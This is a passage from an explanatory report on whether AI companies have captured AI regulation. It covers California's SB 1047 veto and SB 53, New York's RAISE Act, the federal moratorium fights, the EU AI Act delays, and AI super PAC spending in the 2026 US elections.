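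The usual reply to this charge is that frontier AI is already so expensive that regulation adds little to the barrier to entry. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the charge doesn't apply to training runs costing a billion dollars. A $5 million test would add half a percent to that cost. Many proposed rules also apply only to the largest models, so most start-ups would be exempt. Another interviewee doubted the charge because AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but that argument has become weaker since 2024.

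Most of the experts worried instead that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. Moss and Carpenter also argue that the old theory of incumbents buying protection from rivals does not describe modern health, safety and environmental regulation well.

The charge is more convincing when a company wants the law to require exactly what it already does. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might do this to avoid new costs while forcing competitors to match their practices. Other experts thought some companies sincerely cared about public safety. The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motive than either opinion. A company that supports an exemption for small developers and accepts tests it might fail is probably not just trying to keep rivals out. Motive also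 doesn't settle whether a proposal is good, since a test that catches a dangerous model protects the public regardless of why the company supported it.

People who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used 41 Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they have lost. An AI company that opposes all regulation can gain a lot by accusing a rival of wanting to write the rules.

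### Carpenter's test for capture

Daniel Carpenter, whose caution about rules that match one group's wishes appeared earlier, set out with David Moss what someone would need to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things:

- an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
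- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Without this evidence, an agency that merely agrees with companies can look captured. Suppose an agency drops a test from Ruth's rule after companies complain. The companies may have bullied the agency, but they may also have shown that the test didn't work, or voters may have elected a president who wanted lighter rules. Wallach gives the real example of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people said the industry had captured it, and some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency's history, found that its preference for more drilling had broad public support.

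Mistral's lobbying meets only part of the test. Cédric O clearly acted to help the company, but that doesn't show that an exemption would have harmed the public. Nor does it show that his lobbying changed the law, since France had its own reasons to protect a national AI company.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the aims of laws that elected politicians have passed, so an agency would be captured if industry pressure pulled it away from those aims. That could work for the EU's AI Act, but it is much less useful for US federal policy on frontier AI, because Congress hasn't yet passed a law on the subject.

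Wallach thinks Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is so demanding that perhaps no case could meet it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. So when a case doesn't meet the test, that is only weak evidence that the industry behaved well. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They gave these views in early 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's AI order and moved against state laws.

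Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency, and weak if the rules still do more good than harm. They suspect weak capture is much more common. If they are right, Ruth could reasonably support a testing law that companies had watered down, as long as it still caught some dangerous models.

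## What happened when popular AI rules met industry opposition?

Since 2023, companies and trade groups have fought AI rules in California, New York, Washington and Brussels, winning some fights and losing others. Judging how much their lobbying mattered means checking what each proposal required, who paid for the polls, who lobbied on each side, how the text changed and what else could explain the result.

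### A veto in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that came close to Ruth's rule. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers before release, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. If a model caused a disaster or was about to, the state attorney general could have sued a developer that had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of good industry practice.

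The American Prospect collected most of the polls on the bill, and the results depended heavily on who was behind each one. (In California, a bill's "sponsors" include outside groups that promote it.)

| Poll (2024) | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | 77% | Not given |
| July | AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | 59% | Not given |
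| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | Not given |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute together with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's poll differs from the others because of its wording. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full text. Before answering, people read that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive companies and jobs out of California, but they read no argument in favour. The bill would have applied to almost no small start-ups, because few could spend $100 million training a model.

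The AI Policy Institute's late-August question, by contrast, favoured the bill. It mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes but gave no objection to either. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a fairer poll, with wording the institute agreed with Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Respondents heard that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and that future models might help people build biological weapons. Support was 62% overall and 53% among Republicans, but it was softer than those figures suggest. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, only 48% sided with the bill's supporters, while 33% sided with its critics.

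Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each hired a lobbyist with ties to Governor Gavin Newsom. The state bill mattered to the companies nationally because it would have set a de facto national standard while Congress did nothing (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Labour unions and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, who runs an AI company.

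Some opponents had no AI product to protect. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford University's AI institute complained that Wiener's amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

Wiener made those amendments on 15 August. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state could now fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener dropped plans for a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, an easier standard to meet than the "reasonable assurance" in the earlier text. A few changes, such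 as binding rules for auditors, made the bill tougher.

Anthropic negotiated and got a good part of what it wanted. It had asked for several of these changes in July, and Wiener said he had taken its concerns into account. The company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that it still disliked the state's power over auditors. Most Californians surveyed in early August for the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* had not wanted a less aggressive bill.

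The concessions didn't end the opposition. The state Senate had passed the original version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Bustamante. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Wiener's office, reports that the Assembly approved the weaker version by 49 to 15 and the Senate then passed it by only 29 to 9. Between the two Senate votes, eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, criticised it.

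The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. That money may have influenced them, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, and these three represent parts of Silicon Valley, where the AI industry is a large employer.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving its opponents a win after they had lost every important vote in the legislature. They may have persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with them. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, five more than the bill had received there.

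### Did Newsom mean what he said?

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill targeted models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

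A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047. It still relies on size, since it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it puts most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The experts Newsom appointed after the veto warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. If size thresholds had been his main objection to SB 1047, he would probably have objected at least as much to SB 53.

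The larger difference is that SB 53 requires much less. Big developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. They don't have to meet any particular safety standard. Newsom's experts had recommended disclosure under the slogan "trust but verify". He may have preferred it on principle, wanted a law that companies could accept, or both, since either motive would have led him to the same bill.

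SB 53 lost a good deal on its way through the legislature, and the committee's staff wrote that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Here are some of the main ones:

- Wiener dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.
- He raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
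- He removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest. Losing the audits matters most to someone like Ruth, because without them nobody outside a company has to check its claims.

More than 50 organisations registered in support of SB 53, including unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. Nine registered against it or demanded changes, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. These nine got most of the late changes. However, some of the supporters were tiny, and all of them wanted a bill the governor would sign, which gave them a reason to accept cuts.

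The audits are a fairly strong case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Newsom's experts had emphasised independent evaluation, so there was a published view of the public interest, and the text moved away from it in response to opponents. But there is no proof that lobbying caused the change, since Wiener may have expected Newsom to insist on it anyway.

Companies took different positions on SB 53. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Its stated reason for wanting this was that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety, though its position invites the suspicion that it wanted to burden rivals. Government Technology counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents, yet after Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to Tech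 Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Trade groups that some of these companies belong to had asked for a veto.

The public's view of the cuts is harder to establish. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed Californians, significant majorities supported protecting whistleblowers, but few people probably had an opinion on whether the protections should cover contractors. Culpepper's idea of quiet politics predicts that companies will do best on this kind of detail.

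### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote it to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they had no revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the bill's boldest provision, which would bar a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The article also cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, but it does not identify who paid for the poll, so the figure deserves some caution.

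After failing to sway the legislature, industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. It also spent more than $100,000 on online ads against this and other New York bills. About $60,000 of that bought Google ads that appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads offered readers a form letter to send to Hochul.

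Together, these sums come to about a twentieth of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026. But Alphabet and Meta were also paying for lobbying in New York, which they concentrated on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

On the other side, parents and young people urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, in a campaign that the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) publicised. Both camps held fundraisers that benefited her, and The American Prospect quoted unnamed sources who thought she had delayed in order to get as much as possible from each.

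New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her proposal removed key provisions that the industry opposed (Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025)), and legislators refused to accept it unchanged. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what they won back, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the final terms.

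| | RAISE Act as passed | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Releasing a model that fails the company's own tests | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
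| Maximum fine, repeat violation | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The legislators also won a new state office with the power to write further rules. But the final law is much closer to California's than to the bill they had passed. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from big technology companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's own explanation that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That explains her change to the vague ban on models with an "unreasonable risk" better than her change to the $10 million fine, which was already specific.

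Hochul may also have wanted to keep the two big states' rules alike. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the law for reducing the patchwork of state rules. Matching laws are cheaper to follow, and they weaken the argument that Congress must override the states to end the confusion. Hochul had reason to care about that argument, because President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws that same week. Lobbying very probably helped to weaken the RAISE Act, but it wasn't the only pressure to do so.

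Both sides claimed victory. The sponsors called the law a win over "millions in lobbying" (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). If Ruth judged the law against her own rule, she would find that it requires faster incident reports than California does, but still no independent test.

### The state-law moratorium

The federal moratorium on state AI laws reversed the roles, since this time it was mostly companies that wanted a new law.

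In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. This type of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the usual 60 votes. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued against it.

In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the moratorium, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and was fighting the proposal, so it isn't a neutral source. In the same poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, which helps explain why other polls that make people choose between the two seem to contradict each other.

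In Washington, opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws came mainly from officeholders. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

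The margin makes the idea look more unpopular among senators than it was. Once Blackburn's compromise had collapsed, supporters knew they would lose and had little to gain from a recorded vote on the unpopular side. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to remove the provision. The defeat is still striking because the supporters had rich allies, the president's party controlled both chambers, and opponents could not use the filibuster.

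Republican leaders then tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. The AI provisions in the defence bill that became law dealt instead with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Within days, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists possible legal arguments, including that the laws interfere with interstate commerce and violate the First Amendment. The order gave the moratorium's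 supporters much less than a statute would have, but it can make state legislators hesitate to pass AI laws.

### A Republican bill in Utah

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had once worked at Google, proposed requiring frontier model developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. His bill, HB 286, had support from his own party and was closer to the laws in California and New York than to SB 1047. In a February memo to a state Senate leader, the White House opposed the bill outright and called it unfixable. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law.

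Opposition from the president's staff appears to have killed this modest rule in Utah. The staff's aims overlapped with those of many AI companies, so it is hard to say whose influence was decisive. Time was also short, because Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills fail there without federal opposition. Utah's Republican legislators also had more reason to worry about annoying a Republican president than Democrats in Albany did.

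### Congress changes its offer

The White House softened its position after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that before then, officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and dealing with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and in return, for three years, states would lose some of their power to regulate AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would override fewer state laws than the moratorium, only those aimed at the development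 of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told ArcaMax that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock similarly called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but said that as written it was worse than nothing because of the override.

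On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a 269-page draft, the two sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, called the speed surprising. The bill added independent audits. According to its summary, it would still set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

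After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, more members of Congress wanted to be seen acting on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But senators admitted that none of these bills was advancing (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

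By 4 December the three leading proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The first two would rely on independent organisations to test models, which is what Ruth wants, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt other people, and would let a federal AI testing centre limit how quickly a company's models grow more capable. Hashim and colleagues think this power to limit capability growth could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

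All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a sharp change. Eighteen months earlier the House had voted for a ten-year moratorium, and in June even the bipartisan draft had contained a three-year one. Because of this change, Obernolte has not put his name to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Any bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Trump could still veto any that pass. So far, public alarm has changed what members of Congress are willing to propose far more than what they have enacted.

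### The European Union keeps a rule and delays another

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act regulated risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of such models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected and called for codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

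Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were lobbying for lighter rules, and the governments themselves wanted European companies to catch up with American ones. Italy's position probably didn't reflect a lack of public concern, given how worried Italians were about AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the deal of December 2023 gave all developers of general-purpose models some binding duties. It also set stricter duties, including safety evaluation, for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that the stricter duties apply if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold one-tenth as high as California's. Companies did gain lighter duties for many open-source models.

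The fight then moved from what the Act required to when it would apply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration was also complaining about European technology rules. In November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member governments agreed. The change delayed rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules on AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery by a year, to August 2028.

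Industry got much of what it had asked for, but there was also a reason for delay unrelated to lobbying. The original date would have been hard to enforce fairly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards setting out how companies could comply, and several governments were late in naming the authorities to enforce the rules.

The delay also left in place the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and were the part American AI companies had fought hardest over. It postponed protection against unfair hiring algorithms by 16 months but barely weakened protection against untested frontier models, which were Ruth's worry.

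### What happens when the contest moves

Groups that lose in one place often try another. Opponents of the RAISE Act went from the legislature to the governor, and some then spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress. The moratorium's supporters tried the budget bill, then the defence bill, then the president, and then Congress again with a shorter version.

Supporters of regulation do this too. After Newsom's veto, they succeeded with a weaker bill in California and a tougher one in New York. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing even without agreement in Washington.

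Each move can change whose views are heard. SB 53 went through committees that took public testimony and published a list of supporters and opponents. But Wiener's last big amendments were dated 5 September, six days before the committee heard the bill, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. A parents' group run by volunteers may not find out about a new draft until after the vote, while an organisation with a full-time lobbyist in Sacramento can read it over a weekend.

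The public had less opportunity to influence the bill in the governor's office. Hochul did not publish her rewrite of the RAISE Act or hold a hearing on it. New Yorkers learned about it because people who had seen the document talked to reporters, including Lapowsky (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). They could still call or write, and some did, but without the leak they wouldn't have known what to object to. Executive Order 14365 required no public comment.

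When a rule is attached to a large bill, legislators may have to reject unrelated measures to stop it. A senator who disliked the moratorium, for example, might have had to vote against tax cuts or military pay. In Common Sense Media's poll, 52% of voters said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, but few of them are likely to have judged a bill of that size on AI alone.

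Moving the fight can backfire, however. Governors and attorneys general had weeks to organise while the Senate considered the moratorium, and each new attempt to pass it drew more attention. Hochul's rewrite became public while legislators still had time to bargain. A longer fight gives the public more chances to take part, provided someone keeps telling them where it has moved.

### Which explanation fits?

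The results look like this when set beside what most industry lobbyists wanted:

| Contest | What they wanted | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | No law | A veto |
| SB 53 | No law, or a narrower one | A narrower law |
| RAISE Act | A veto, or California's terms | Most of California's terms |
| Moratorium in Congress | A federal ban on state AI laws | Two defeats |
| Executive Order 14365 | Limits on state AI laws | Threats and lawsuits, but no override |
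| EU rules for general-purpose models | Voluntary codes | Binding duties with some exemptions |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | A long delay | A delay of 12 to 16 months |

SB 1047 is the best evidence that industry dominates AI policy. The bill failed despite clear public support in the most balanced poll and large majorities in both chambers. The cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act also support this view. The best evidence against it is the moratorium, which failed twice even though rich companies wanted it and their allies held power. The EU's binding duties for general-purpose models are further evidence against it, as are the California and New York laws, which a dominant industry that wanted no state regulation should have been able to block.

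Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that defenders of current law usually win explains the veto, the moratorium and Utah. It does not easily explain SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which all changed the law over organised opposition. Their finding about allies in high office fits these cases better. Newsom and Hochul could each block a bill alone, and companies gained the most when one of these two governors was making the decision. Companies lost when governors and attorneys general opposed them to defend their own states' powers.

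How much voters cared about AI explains less than one might expect. SB 1047 got far more press coverage than SB 53, yet Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Press coverage doesn't show that voters cared, though. In the Chamber's poll, 87% of likely voters had recently heard some or a lot about AI, but that doesn't show that they knew about the bill, let alone that they would punish Newsom for vetoing it. The moratorium's defeat is also hard to explain this way, because few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in the summer of 2025.

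The idea that companies win more often on technical details than on easily understood rules explains outcomes within each law better than differences between laws. Companies often failed to stop requirements that anyone could understand, such as making big developers publish their safety plans. They did much better on revenue thresholds, maximum fines and the definition of a reportable incident. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, and that requirement survived in California, New York and the EU. California dropped independent audits, and New York dropped the ban on releasing models that fail their own tests.

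The autumn of 2026 is the first real test of the salience theory, because far more voters now say AI should be a priority. The tougher bills in Congress, which would not override stronger state laws, fit the theory, but the coming change of party control could also explain them. A better test will come if one of the bills reaches a vote with its independent testing requirement intact and companies try to remove that requirement in committee.

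## Did AI money decide the 2026 US elections?

There is little sign that AI money decided who would control Congress. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the day of the midterm elections. The money came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The candidate it helped most lost his primary in June, and most of the Republicans it helped in close races lost in November.

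### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, started in August 2025. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It spends through two committees, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which raised a huge fund in 2024 to help its allies in both parties and punish its critics.

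Public First, which favours tighter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It too has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a linked nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reported. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's terms bar the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First $1 million.

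Those terms may matter less than they seem to, because if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's gift lets it spend other donors' money on elections. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, because the nonprofit doesn't name its donors. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads it, told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

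The two rival networks disagree less than they appear to. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both want some safeguards, including protections for children. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that it opposes state laws, and Carson said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. They mainly differ over how strong a federal law should be before it replaces state laws.

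Several smaller groups also spent money. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, opposed candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, helped Republicans running for the Senate. Meta set up committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate one for California, so their spending is not included in the federal totals. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) described heavy spending on state races by both sides of the regulation debate.

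### Advertisements about other things

Many of the industry's ads hardly mentioned AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". In the Illinois Democratic primaries the same month, AI and crypto groups promised voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

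The ad probably left out AI regulation because most voters want more of it, so asking for less could hurt the candidate. The network needs its candidate to win and to remember who helped, but it doesn't need voters to agree with it. Gober's primary victory therefore doesn't show whether Texas Republicans want light regulation, since the ad didn't raise the issue.

Candidates and parties were more willing to talk about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Parties post these messages publicly because they are not allowed to coordinate with super PACs in private. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One Montana ad featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano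 warning that AI might cause human extinction.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the winner of the June Democratic primary was almost certain to get the seat. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop Bores and to oppose politicians elsewhere who, in its view, were risking America's lead in AI.

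Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of their spending on all the primaries. Leading the Future accounted for a little over $8 million. Estimates of Public First's share range from about $12 million in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* to about $15 million in Sataua's article. Politico counted more than $18 million in support of Bores from Public First and other pro-regulation groups, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

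Bores came a close second among five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, was another state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, thought Public First had simply lost because Bores, whom it backed, had lost. He said "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. He had an incentive to see it that way, having just spent at least $12 million on the losing side. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

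Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI and so had less reason to flatter Public First, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, since Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores doesn't. Leading the Future's election-night statement didn't mention Bores and stressed the group's support for "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

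The result can't show whether the attack ads worked. In a close race, $8 million of advertising could have made Bores lose. But the attack also brought him money and attention, and he might have done worse without it. The better-funded side lost, so the bigger budget doesn't always win. The effect on policy was probably small either way, because Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

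### Few contested seats in the autumn

After the primaries, the big networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

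Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre build-out. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline" over the industry's support for her. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The group still had $20 million unspent, however, so it could have funded more close races.

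Spending on candidates in safe seats is also a cheap way to earn their goodwill. That may be mainly why Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026) gives the results of the main competitive races that involved AI money. The vote shares are from the morning after the election.

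| Race | Who spent | On what | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future's network | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future's network | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
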